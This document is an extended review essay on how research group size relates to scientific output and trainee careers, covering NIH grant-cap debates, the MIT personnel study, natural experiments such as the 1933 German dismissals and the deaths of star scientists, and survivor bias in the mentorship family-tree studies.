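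Wahls also cites a comparison by Jon Lorsch, Berg's successor at NIGMS. An investigator's first standard project grant, worth $200,000 a year in direct costs, is associated with about five papers over its term, while a third grant of the same size is associated with about one more. Wahls infers that about 80% of the money in third grants would do more good if it went to investigators with no grant. The drop from about five papers to one is much steeper than any in the British survey, where the twelfth member added as many papers as the third.

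Some of the fall must be dilution, since the first grant gets the credit for the PI's own ideas and effort. Differences in research costs could explain another part, because someone who runs clinical trials needs several grants to produce what a theorist produces with one. Lauer and colleagues partly checked for this and found the same pattern within separate NIH institutes, among elite investigators, and in research on humans and on other organisms taken separately, so expensive research is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But funding is a poor measure of group size, and none of these analyses shows whether a PI with three grants had twenty poorly supervised students or six people and a costly microscope.

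### Limits on grants per investigator

In May 2017 NIH's director, Francis Collins, proposed to act on this evidence with a points system called the Grant Support Index. Investigators who scored more than 21 points, the equivalent of three standard project grants, would have had to reduce their grant load. Collins expected to free enough money for about 1,600 new awards. The American Thoracic Society's *NIH Scraps Controversial Grant Cap* (2017) put the sum at $250 million. NIH dropped the plan a month later.

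Research Professional News (2017) reported that researchers and NIH advisers had worried that the limit would discourage collaboration, complex trials and training. A PI close to the limit has a reason to turn down a share in someone else's project, or the job of running a training grant, if it counts toward the limit. Other opponents thought that the best scientists should get the most money. One, quoted in the petition *Cap NIH funding for individual Investigators*, compared leading scientists to the quarterback Tom Brady, whom any team would want on the field for every play. The comparison is of limited help because even Brady could play only one position at a time. Lauer and colleagues' results concern what a leading scientist does with a fourth grant, and a scientist can be better than everyone else and still use that grant badly.

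The petition's supporters replied that money for younger scientists has to come from somewhere. About 70% of NIH-funded scientists had a single standard grant, and without a cap at the top, helping one small laboratory might take away another's only grant. Wahls supported a cap but thought NIH had chosen the wrong unit. About four in five investigators with more than $1 million a year had three grants or fewer, so a limit of three would not have affected them. Collins said NIH "didn't have sufficient confidence" in the plan, according to Kwon in The Scientist. NIH instead set aside $1.1 billion over five years for early- and mid-career investigators.

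NIH now limits each investigator to six applications as a PI per calendar year, and a jointly led application counts toward the limit of every PI on it, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2026). Since hardly anyone wins six grants in a year, the rule restricts the number of applications more than the size of laboratories.

In June 2026 NIH returned to the idea of capping the grants themselves and asked for comments on three possible limits in its *Proposal to Cap the Number of Simultaneous Research Project Grants* (2026).

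| Most grants one PI could hold | Money freed | Share of the project-grant budget | Grants this would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

In 2025, 10.7% of PIs had three or more such grants and 3.6% had four or more. The proposed cap is based partly on diminishing returns and partly on concerns about supervision. NIH suggests that PIs may be unable to oversee teams that are too large and complex, and expects a cap to improve the mentoring of trainees. The grant records contain no measure of supervision, so they cannot be used to test that explanation.

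Nearly 3,300 people and organisations responded. About 40% opposed the proposal, 27% supported it and 32% had mixed views, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). Respondents chose to write in, so these figures do not show what scientists in general think. Opponents doubted that the number of grants reflects an investigator's ability to oversee the work, and warned that senior scientists might stop inviting junior colleagues to lead projects jointly. Both supporters and opponents said a PI could get around the cap by putting a colleague's name on a grant and continuing to run the project. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, recommended a limit of three grants, with jointly led grants counted as fractions. NIH published its summary in August without choosing a cap.

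About 750 respondents wanted a limit on dollars instead, the same point Wahls had made. NIH's figures support this view, since they imply an average of about $675,000 for each new grant. A PI with two average grants would comply with the strictest proposed cap and still have about $1.35 million, which could pay for a large laboratory.

### Staff lists from MIT

Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, measured laboratory size by the number of members rather than by funding. They used complete personnel lists for the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1966 to 2000, covering 119 PIs and 5,694 laboratory members. Each observation is one laboratory in one year. The 1,482 observations contain 20,324 years of members' work, so the average laboratory had nearly 14 members at a time and the average member stayed for about three and a half years.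 They then related the number of members of each type to the number of papers the laboratory published in a year.

Larger laboratories published more. Liu estimates that one more member adds a quarter of a publication in a laboratory of about ten people, slightly smaller than the department's average. If this is a yearly figure, like the study's measure of output, it is lower than the 0.38 papers a year that each member added in the British survey. The two sets of laboratories worked decades apart, and author lists have grown since, which raises everyone's count of papers and may explain why one of the world's leading biology departments has the lower figure.

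Liu's finding that this gain shrank as laboratories grew conflicts with the linear relationship that Cook and colleagues found. The MIT records deserve more weight on this point because laboratories of fifteen were common there but uncommon in the British sample. The most natural reading of the two studies is that marginal output stays fairly steady in small groups and falls in large ones, though the evidence for the fall is thin because it comes from a single department.

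Conti and Liu were mainly interested in who the members were. They distinguished postdocs who had won their own fellowships from those the PI paid, and looked separately at papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, which they call breakthroughs.

| Type of member | Link with all papers | Link with papers in the three journals |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs with a fellowship | Strong | Clear |
| Postdocs without a fellowship | Strong | None detected |
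| Graduate students | Slight | As large as for postdocs with a fellowship |
| Technicians | None detected | Clear |

Postdocs accounted for most of the department's publications. Conti and Liu found the same when they weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor. Similarly, in the British survey, a postdoc was associated with more than twice as many papers as a doctoral student.

More surprisingly, students mattered as much as postdocs with fellowships for papers in the three famous journals, though they hardly affected the total. One possible reason is that a student has about five years and can take on a risky project, while a postdoc on a short contract needs papers for the next job application. Conti and Liu's data cannot confirm this. A paper in *Nature* is also a rough measure of a breakthrough, since editors' tastes and the PI's reputation affect what gets published.

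The two kinds of postdoc may differ because fellowship committees pick better scientists, or because having their own money frees fellows to choose bolder projects. If the first explanation is right, a fellowship would be a useful signal to a PI who is recruiting. If the second is right, PIs would have a reason to give every postdoc more freedom. A fellow also costs the PI less, so grant records would miss part of the laboratory's workforce.

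Technicians made no detectable difference to the number of papers in Britain either, but the MIT results suggest that they may still be worth hiring. Difficult experiments may depend on someone who knows the equipment and stays for years, even if the laboratory does not publish more often as a result. Also, perhaps only rich and successful laboratories could afford technicians.

### Strasbourg and the elite American universities

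The economists Nicolas Carayol and Mireille Matt studied laboratories at a university in Strasbourg and concluded in 2004 that small ones were more productive, which they described as consistent with earlier work. Lemire (2015), in *Large well-funded laboratories*, quotes them to support the broader claim that small teams are "consistently more productive". The studies in Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues' review were too evenly split to support that claim. French laboratories also tend to have several permanent researchers who can each direct students, so a small laboratory in Strasbourg does not necessarily have few trainees per supervisor.

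Zhang, Wapman, Larremore and Clauset (2022) asked why professors at elite American universities publish more than their colleagues elsewhere. They had productivity data for 78,000 academics in 25 disciplines. To separate the effect of the person from that of the place, one part of the study, covering 778 people, matched pairs of mid-career researchers in which one moved to a university with more funded students and postdocs and the other to a university with fewer. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises the result as showing that the elite universities' advantage came from this extra labour, which allowed professors to run larger groups that published more, and not from differences in talent.

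Tracking professors who change universities is clearly better than comparing professors who stay put, because a professor brings the same talent to both jobs. Other differences remain, since a university with many funded students may also offer lighter teaching and better equipment, and it tends to recruit people whose work is about to attract attention. The result concerns total output, so it is compatible with the evidence that output per person falls as groups grow. But it weakens the common assumption that large groups publish a lot mainly because the best scientists lead them.

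### Following the same laboratory over time

Records that run for years allow a researcher to compare a laboratory with its own past. Suppose that a well-known PI has 12 members and publishes ten papers a year, and a less well-known one has four members and publishes four. A single head count gives a difference of six papers for eight members, or 0.75 papers each. Now suppose that both PIs hire two more people and each publishes half a paper a year more than before. The gain is 0.25 papers for each new member, a third of the first estimate. The rest of the apparent effect came from the first PI being better known, or better at the job, and it disappears when the PI is the same person before and after. (These numbers are invented, and the error in a real sample could be larger or smaller.)

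Long records also help researchers account for the delay between research and publication, which distorts a one-day head count. With yearly staff lists, a researcher can match each year's papers to the people who were there when the work was done.

The contribution of one more trainee may also vary by decade. In *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, a companion study of the MIT department, Conti and Liu (2014) compared trainees who arrived at different times between 1970 and 2000. Later arrivals took longer to publish their first paper as first author and wrote fewer such papers. They had more coauthors, mostly from outside their own laboratory. Conti and Liu attributed these changes to the growing amount that a young scientist has to learn and to the shortage of permanent academic jobs. Over the same period, the department's laboratories took on more postdocs, while the number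 of students stayed about the same. Someone who compared large laboratories of the 1990s with small ones of the 1960s without allowing for the date could easily mistake a change that affected laboratories of every size for an effect of size.

Even the best records do not fully remove endogeneity. After an important discovery, a PI may hire more people and publish several papers on it, even though the new members contributed little. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one handles this problem better, because the two groups should have had similar prospects before the decision.

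## Natural experiments and the problem of cause

Large groups usually publish more papers than small ones, but part of the difference probably comes from their principal investigators' ability and past success. Researchers try to remove this bias with natural experiments, which use events that changed a scientist's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the scientist's ability.

### How ability can look like an effect of size

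Suppose that funders recognise able PIs and give them more money for staff. In case A below, the members contribute nothing, and each group publishes only the papers that its PI would have written alone. In case B, each member adds two papers, but the least productive PIs have the largest groups. (The numbers are invented and cover five years.)

| Members besides the PI | Case A: PI's own papers | Case A: group's papers | Case B: PI's own papers | Case B: group's papers |
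|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 26 |
| 7 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 26 |

The line through case A is papers = 10 + 2 × members, nearly the same as the line Cook and colleagues fitted to British biology. Members of British laboratories do contribute, but a survey at a single point in time can't show how much of the slope is due to their work.

In case B the line is flat, so extra members appear to add no papers, although each adds two. This could happen if very able PIs preferred to stay at the bench with one or two students, or if departments gave extra staff to PIs with heavy administrative duties. Expensive research, such as clinical trials, could have a similar effect.

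The bias in case A is probably more common, because funders reward success. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* reports that better-funded laboratories had better-cited top papers, whether the funding came before or after those papers were published. Money that arrives after publication can't have improved the paper, so at least part of the link must exist because success attracts funding. The average citation rate of a laboratory's papers hardly changed with funding.

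Good students also seek out famous scientists. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied German mathematics departments of the 1920s and 1930s, where outstanding students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates. A quarter of the students who graduated from the ten best departments later became full professors, compared with 12% of those from other departments. Some of this gap must exist because stronger students chose the better departments. Similarly, the twelve members of a famous PI's group may publish a lot because they were the best applicants, in which case a thirteenth member of ordinary ability would add less than the group's average output per member.

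Authorship customs create another problem, because a new member's papers usually count as the PI's too. Suppose a student writes three papers in one laboratory and would have written two in another. The PI's count rises by three, although the student's choice of laboratory added only one paper to the total. If the PI's authorship was honorary, the PI may have had little to do with even that one. *Perish and publish* reports that some biomedical scientists are named as authors on papers published after their deaths, twenty or more in some cases. Much of that work presumably began while they were alive, but a scientist's publication record can clearly keep growing for a while without the scientist's supervision.

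### Ways to separate size from ability

The simplest remedy, comparing a PI with the same PI in other years, uses fixed effects, which give every PI a separate constant:

papers = PI's constant + year's constant + *b* × members + error

The PI's constant accounts for talent, reputation and anything else that stays the same, so *b* depends only on how output changes when a group grows or shrinks. In case A, if a PI hired two more people and nothing else changed, output would stay the same and *b* would correctly come out as zero. The method fails if something else that affects output changes along with the group's size, as when a PI hires after a breakthrough.

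Another remedy is an instrument, something that changes a group's resources but has no other connection to its output. Sattari and Weinberg (2018), in *Public Research Funding and Scientific Productivity*, built one for 137,499 NIH-funded PIs over 31 years. NIH's 27 institutes and centres specialise in particular diseases or parts of the body, and political decisions largely determine their budgets. When Congress favours cancer research, cancer researchers are more likely to get money, regardless of how good they are. Sattari and Weinberg assigned PIs to institutes based on their first year in the data, so that PIs who later moved to better-funded areas would not distort the result.

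The calculation divides the effect of a budget increase on PIs' papers by its effect on their funding. In an invented example, if the increase raised the funding of the PIs attached to an institute by 10% and their papers by 2%, the elasticity of papers with respect to funding would be 0.2. This works only if the budget affects a PI's papers solely through the PI's own funding. That is a strong assumption, since a larger cancer budget also pays for collaborators in other laboratories, who may put the PI's name on their papers.

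Researchers can also study a country where research success brings little extra funding. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* describes the Italian system, in which the government distributed most university money according to size and activities, and only about 4% of universities' income depended on assessed quality. Good and bad scientists were also spread fairly evenly across universities. Endogeneity should therefore be weaker there than in Britain or the United States, so it is more informative that most Italian fields showed no link between the number of academics in a unit and their productivity.

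### Applicants near the funding line

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used the cut-off in NIH grant decisions to study applications for standard project grants submitted between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers score each application, and an institute funds those with the best scores until the money runs out. If applicants just on either side of the cut-off later differ in output, the grant is probably the reason.

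Institutes sometimes fund applications that fall below the funding line. Officials may choose these because they look promising, so comparing funded with unfunded applicants could still mix the effect of the grant with differences between the applicants. Jacob and Lefgren therefore compared applicants above and below the line, whether or not they got the grant, and divided the difference in output by the difference in the chance of a grant. For example, if clearing the line raised the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points and output by half a paper, the estimated effect of a grant would be one paper.

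Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of around 7%. This is far less than the correlations would suggest. At the rate Cook and colleagues found, two extra members would add nearly four papers in that time, and a grant of this size could pay for more than two members. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports a median of six papers per NIH grant. If both figures are roughly right, most of the papers credited to a grant near the funding cutoff would have appeared without it.

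The papers could have appeared because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren could not observe all of this other funding, and they point out that their estimate therefore understates the effect of research money. If unsuccessful applicants replaced two thirds of the money they missed, the extra paper would come from only the remaining third. The result is most useful to NIH, which has to choose between applicants near the funding cutoff. It is less useful to a PI who wants to know what another postdoc would add, since the winners could have spent the money on equipment and the losers could have kept all their staff.

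The design also depends on comparing applicants with very similar scores. In the same study of percentile scores, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in output among funded applications in the top 20 percentiles, which suggests that reviewers are not separating very good scientists from mediocre ones near the funding cutoff. But each percentile point was still associated with a difference of 0.13 papers. Applicants ten points apart would therefore differ by 1.3 papers on average, more than the effect Jacob and Lefgren found, so a comparison across a wide band of scores has to adjust for the scores.

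José Miguel Benavente and colleagues used a similar cut-off in 2012 to study Chile's national research fund. They found that grants increased the number of papers but not their quality.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while many departments lost nobody. The reasons for these losses were unrelated to the productivity of the colleagues and students who stayed.

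*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) followed the scientists who remained at Germany's 33 universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues they lost had a significant effect on their output, both in whole departments and in specialities such as theoretical physics. If good colleagues make a scientist more productive, output should have fallen in the departments with the heaviest losses.

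The result counts against Kenna and Berche's critical-mass model, in which colleagues improve one another's research. It tests that model better than the British assessment scores do, because German departments did not choose whom to lose. But it doesn't show that scientists gain nothing from one another, since losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This effect came entirely from people who had written together in the previous four years. Scientists who lost a high-quality coauthor also published less of their other work. The finding about local colleagues deserves more confidence than the one about coauthors, because the abstract of Waldinger's published version (2012) repeats only the first.

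The dismissals hurt doctoral students more. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger used records of all 690 people who completed a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work from before the dismissals. The 41 mathematicians dismissed in 1933 and 1934 were 18% of the profession but had produced 47% of its output by this measure. Universities were slow to replace them, partly because the states did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same post.

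Waldinger then compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in departments that did not. A rise of one standard deviation in the quality of the professors had these effects:

| Student's outcome | Average | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
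| Citations over a lifetime | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These are large effects. Students suffered while professors did not, possibly because young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their own university, as another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests. Disruption may also have caused part of the harm, since students who were halfway through a thesis in 1933 suddenly had to find another supervisor.

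The dismissals also reduced the number of professors, leaving more students for each one who remained. In some departments, such as Aachen, the dismissed professors were less productive than their colleagues, so average quality rose while the number of professors fell. Waldinger used such variation to estimate the effects of quality and numbers separately. He told Times Higher Education that the higher ratio of students to teachers did not explain the harm.

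This is weak evidence that a good supervisor can take on more doctoral students without harming them, because the ratio is a poor measure of supervision. It counts all the mathematics students in a cohort, and only about 8% of them at the time took a doctorate. Most became schoolteachers. Of two professors in departments with the same ratio, one could have had one doctoral student and the other ten.

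Waldinger concluded that governments should set up large doctoral programmes at a few excellent universities. His results support choosing excellent universities. But concentrating students there would give each leading professor more of them, and the study did not test whether those professors would teach thirty students as well as they taught five.

### Deaths of leading scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) used sudden deaths to estimate how much scientists contribute to their coauthors' work. The study started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5%, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 had died at 67 or younger while still active in research, and 112 of those deaths were ones that colleagues could not have anticipated. These 112 scientists had an average of 47 coauthors each among medical school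 faculty, which gave 5,267 pairs of deceased scientist and coauthor.

Azoulay and colleagues matched each coauthor of a star who had died with a coauthor of a star who was still alive. The two were at similar stages of their careers, and their output had followed a similar path until the death. Comparing coauthors' output before and after the death would not have been enough, because collaborations tend to become more productive, peak and then fade, so a coauthor's output might have fallen even if the star had lived.

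After a star scientist died, coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall was larger for coauthors who worked on closely related topics and for those of the most cited stars. It was no larger when the star had good connections at NIH, which suggests that coauthors lost a source of ideas more than a source of influence. Across 47 coauthors, the loss equals the output of two to four average ones. A study that counts only the papers of a PI's own group would miss this contribution to coauthors' output.

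The coauthors were established academics, most of them with their own laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues stress that they measured effects between laboratories, not the effects of mentorship, so their result doesn't show what the star's students and postdocs lost, or whether a star with a group of thirty gave each member less than a star with a group of five.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used a larger sample of 452 deaths to study whole research fields. After a star died, former collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, not because the stars controlled money or journals. A famous group's papers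 may therefore partly replace work that others would have done, so funding the group's expansion could add less to science than it adds to the group's own output.

A similar effect on collaborators occurs in companies. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2015) studied the early deaths of 4,714 American inventors. Eight years later, the inventors' former collaborators were earning 4% less, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. They favour the explanation that people who have worked together for years build up knowledge useful only within that team. If this also holds in laboratories, replacing an experienced member with a newcomer would reduce output even with the same head count.

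### Changing the number of people under one PI

None of these events changed only the number of people working under a PI. Jacob and Lefgren's cut-off changed a PI's funding, the dismissals removed colleagues and supervisors, and the deaths removed star scientists. These events provide good evidence that supervisors and collaborators matter, but only indirect evidence about how many people one supervisor should have.

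The mass termination of American research grants in 2025 comes somewhat closer. The government ended many of them because of their subject or a dispute with the university, not because the PI had been unproductive. Researchers could use payroll records to identify the laboratories that lost people as a result, and compare them with similar laboratories that kept their grants. However, a terminated grant takes away supplies and equipment as well as salaries, some universities covered the gap for a time, and courts ordered some grants restored. Laboratories that kept their funding may also have stopped hiring out of caution, which would make the losses look less harmful than they were. Biomedical projects can take years, so many of the papers these laboratories published in 2026 probably describe work done before the cuts.

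A proper experiment would start with PIs who all want to expand. A funder would decide by lottery whether each PI got zero, two or four new posts, and would give every group enough money for supplies so that only the number of people differed. A second lottery would assign new members from a common pool so that famous PIs did not get the best ones. After five or more years, researchers would compare the groups' total output, counted fractionally, and the trainees' later careers.

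The researchers would also count the papers of each group's existing members separately, to distinguish thin supervision from dilution. They would have to follow the applicants who did not get a place too, because a paper that a student would have written elsewhere is not a gain to science.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because output varies so much between PIs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* papers between two sets of PIs, each set needs about

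16 × (standard deviation)² / *d*²

Two extra members would add about four papers over five years at the British rate. If the standard deviation were 20 papers, detecting this difference would take 400 PIs in each set. If each PI's earlier output explained three quarters of the variation, adjusting for it would reduce the number needed to 100. Finding the size at which marginal output starts to fall would take more PIs, since it requires comparing groups of several sizes.

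The hardest part would probably be persuading PIs and students to let a lottery match them. A funder could instead randomise only the posts and let PIs recruit as usual. The result would then combine the effect of a larger group with the effect of accepting weaker applicants, which makes it less useful for explaining why output changes. But a PI deciding whether to hire faces both effects, so the combined figure may be more practical.

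## Academic family trees: what happens to trainees of large groups

Research groups train scientists as well as publish papers, and a group's paper count doesn't show what became of the people who worked there. Waldinger could follow German mathematics students because he had records of every doctorate. In other fields, researchers use academic family trees, which link scientists to the people who trained them and the people they later trained.

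### From family tree to data set

Volunteers record who supervised whom on a website called the Academic Family Tree. The site began with neuroscience and has grown to about 740,000 training relationships in 112 fields, mainly between mentors and their doctoral students, postdocs and research assistants. Researchers match each person to a database of publications to see how many people a mentor trained at around the same time, what each trainee went on to publish, and whether the trainee ever trained anyone.

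Treating senior coauthors as mentors can be seriously misleading, though it is easier than tracing a family tree. Researchers who did so in a paper on female mentors retracted it after three reviewers criticised the measure, according to The Scientist's *Paper Recommends Women Avoid Female Mentors, Drawing Outrage*.

Family trees have gaps too. They list formal supervisors, so they leave out the postdoc who taught a student how to run the experiments. They also depend on volunteers to enter each name, which could bias comparisons of large and small groups. Suppose that a famous mentor and a lesser-known one each trained ten people, four of whom became PIs. Volunteers enter all ten of the famous mentor's trainees, but only the four PIs and one other trainee for the lesser-known mentor. In the database, the famous mentor then has a group of ten, 40% of whom became PIs, and the other has a group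 of five, 80% of whom did.

### Survival in large and small groups

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compared trainees in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, matching 309,654 scientists to 9,248,726 papers. The final version, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, is titled "Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups", so "thrive" now describes the big groups. It covers 1.5 million scientists and 1.8 million mentorships, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*. Which group size looks better depends on whether one counts the trainees who left academia.

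To measure the size of a trainee's group, Xing and colleagues counted everyone the same mentor trained who graduated within five years before or after that trainee. Among trainees who graduated in the same year, they classed the quarter with the highest counts as coming from "big" groups and the quarter with the lowest as coming from "small" ones. The count is larger than the number of people in the laboratory at any one time. If a mentor's trainees stay for four years each, ten graduates in ten years means about four trainees at once. Comparing the top and bottom quarters can't show at what size a group becomes too large.

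A trainee "survived" if they had at least one recorded trainee of their own within 25 years. Xing and colleagues included only people who graduated by 1995, so that everyone had the full 25 years. The definition is demanding, since someone who publishes for decades without formally supervising anyone counts as a dropout. The results were similar when they instead defined survival as still publishing ten years after graduation.

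In the 2025 version, trainees from large groups had survival rates 38 to 48% lower, in relative terms, than trainees from small groups between the 1980s and 1995. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives rates from the 2022 version. In physics in 1990, 61% of trainees from small groups survived, compared with 33% of those from large groups, a gap of 28 percentage points, or 46% in relative terms. The pattern also held at institutions of different prestige, according to the 2025 abstract, which NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, reproduces on its website. So it doesn't arise merely because large groups are more common at certain kinds of university.

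The trainees from large groups who did survive had more citations a year than survivors from small groups, and more trainees of their own.

### How dropout can flatter the survivors

The survivors' success does not show that large groups train people better. If weaker trainees are more likely to leave, a group that loses more people will have stronger survivors, even if it taught them nothing extra. In the invented example below, 100 people train in small groups and 100 in large ones. Each set has one person at each ability level from 1 to 100, training makes no difference, and the weakest leave first. The numbers who stay match the 1990 physics rates.

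| | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Average ability at the start | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Trainees who stay | 61 | 33 |
| Average ability of those who stay | 70 | 84 |

Large groups seem to produce much better scientists, although the two sets of trainees were identical. This is survivor bias.

Xing and colleagues made the comparison both for everyone who started and for only those who stayed. With the dropouts included, trainees from small groups averaged more citations a year in all three fields and had more trainees of their own in physics and neuroscience. In chemistry, trainees from large groups still trained more people. When Xing and colleagues randomly shuffled trainees among mentors while keeping group sizes the same, the differences disappeared, so the way they divided the data had not created them.

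Shuffling doesn't remove survivor bias from the comparison of survivors, though, and this affects the study's claim that survivors from large groups held more than their share of places among the most cited scientists. In physics, the excess fell from 38% to 18% between 1960 and 1995. In the invented example, people from large groups make up 33 of the 94 survivors, or 35%, but half of the very best, because the best never leave. That is an excess of 42% with no benefit from training. Real dropout is less selective, but even much less selective dropout could produce an excess of 18%.

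Among people who graduated in chemistry and physics between 1990 and 1995, those from large groups were more likely to train nobody, but also more likely to train at least five people. Higher dropout alone cannot explain the second result, because the figures include everyone who started. So large groups either give some trainees an advantage or attract people who already want to run a large laboratory. Neuroscience did not show this pattern.

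### Trainees of busy mentors

Trainees were also less likely to survive if their mentor published a lot. Xing and colleagues attribute both findings to thin supervision. Their best evidence is that in large groups, trainees who later survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who later dropped out, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. This would be expected if mentors of small groups gave all their trainees similar attention and mentors of large groups concentrated on a few.

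But a mentor may write more papers with the trainees who are already doing best, or with those who say they want an academic career. Joint papers would then reflect a trainee's promise or plans rather than help the trainee stay in academia. Even so, the contrast between large and small groups suggests that a large group's average can hide very unequal treatment of its trainees.

Xing and colleagues matched trainees from large and small groups who had similar mentors and early records. Those from large groups still had clearly lower odds of survival. However, group size may affect some of the characteristics they matched on. If a crowded laboratory causes a student to write fewer papers in the first five years, comparing only students with the same number of early papers hides part of the damage. A mentor's career paper count also includes many papers that trainees wrote. The matched estimate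 is therefore hard to interpret as the effect of moving a given student to a smaller group.

Matching also can't fully correct the gaps in the family tree. Xing and colleagues chose the three best-covered fields and adjusted for each mentor's papers and citations. That adjustment should help if famous mentors have more complete records. But volunteers may be more likely to remember a former student who became a professor than one who left academia, especially if the mentor was obscure.

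### Early and late students of the same mathematicians

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used a separate family tree for mathematics to count the students trained by 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. This number was a reasonable sign of success, since members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained 14 students on average, compared with 3.1 for other mathematicians, and mathematicians with more students had also published more.

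Malmgren and colleagues then shuffled the tree 1,000 times, keeping the dates and each person's number of students, to see what to expect if mentors made no difference. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people in their whole career trained 37% more students than expected. When mentors trained ten or more, their students from the first third of their career trained 29% more people than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

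The same mentors trained both the early and the late students, so lasting differences in talent between mentors can't explain this contrast. Malmgren and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Successful mathematicians may spend less time on each student as their careers progress, or ambitious students may seek out rising mathematicians while less ambitious students choose established ones.

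The evidence on mentors with few students is weaker because Malmgren and colleagues kept only people in the tree's largest connected network. A mentor with no recorded supervisor and a single student is more likely to connect to that network if the student had many academic descendants, so the restriction may have removed some of the least successful students of mentors with few students.

The number of students someone trained over a career is also a poor guide to how busy they were. A mathematician who trained ten students over forty years, each for four years, had one student at a time on average. In chemistry and neuroscience, Xing and colleagues found that trainees of more senior mentors were slightly more likely to survive in academia, so the decline among students trained late in a mentor's career may be specific to mathematics.

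### Mentoring skill at a given group size

Mentors with equally large groups can differ greatly in how well they train people. *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (Kellogg Insight, 2020) describes a study by Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi of 37,157 scientists and their papers from 1960 to 2017. The researchers grouped mentors who worked in the same field, at equally prestigious universities, and had similar numbers of students, papers and citations. Each group included some mentors who later won a major scientific prize. The study looked only at students who trained before the prize, so they could not have chosen their mentor because of it.

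Students of the future prizewinners were almost six times as likely to become "superstars", meaning highly cited scientists who had won prizes and belonged to the National Academy. Uzzi thinks these students had learned unwritten skills, such as how to choose a research question. If so, a skilled mentor with eight trainees could easily do more for each of them than a poor mentor with three.

In their first ten years, the future prizewinners' students published less and received fewer citations than the other students, and they pulled ahead only in the second decade. Uzzi's explanation is that bold work takes longer to win recognition. Another possible explanation is the mentors' fame. By the second decade, many of the mentors had presumably won their prizes, and a famous mentor can nominate former students for honours and draw attention to their work.

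Survivor bias is a problem here too. Roberta Sinatra, one of Xing's coauthors, told Chemistry World that the study leaves out trainees who never published or who left early. She asked whether future prizewinners might have more failed trainees because they are too focused on their own careers to help weak students. That would resemble the pattern she and her colleagues found in large groups.

The most successful students of future prizewinners later worked on different topics from their mentors. This is consistent with the finding that joint papers during training are associated with survival, because a student may need a mentor's close involvement at first and independence later. *Exaptation* (2024) warns that close collaboration can make a trainee dependent, and that some mentors don't let trainees take projects with them when they leave.

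### Supervision and autonomy in Japanese laboratories

Family trees show how many trainees a mentor had, but not how much supervision each one received. *Impact of Ph.D. training* (Shibayama and Kobayashi, 2017) draws on a national survey in which 5,052 of the 16,445 people who completed doctoral programmes in Japan in 2012 described who had instructed them and how often. About half said their official supervisor had instructed them at least once a week, while 11% said no faculty member had instructed them as often as once a month.

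Students who saw their official supervisor more often were more likely to get their degree on time. The estimates imply that if a student supervised once a quarter had a 50% chance of finishing on time, a similar student supervised weekly would have only about a 57% chance. Frequent supervision was also linked to academic careers, but among those who got their degree, the link for official supervisors was no longer significant. Across the whole sample, students whose supervisors instructed them more often did not publish more.

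In science and engineering, students who were often instructed by postdocs or senior students were less likely to have an academic career. Shibayama and Kobayashi suspect that these students worked in large laboratories with strong internal competition, but the survey did not record laboratory size. Students who received frequent instruction from anyone were more satisfied, even when that instruction did not improve their other outcomes, so students can be satisfied with a laboratory that trains them poorly.

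Supervisors choose whom to see, so it is hard to tell whether supervision itself affects how much students publish. They may give more time to promising students, which would exaggerate the benefit of supervision, or to struggling ones, which would hide it. At lower-ranked universities, students with more supervision published slightly less, probably because they needed more help.

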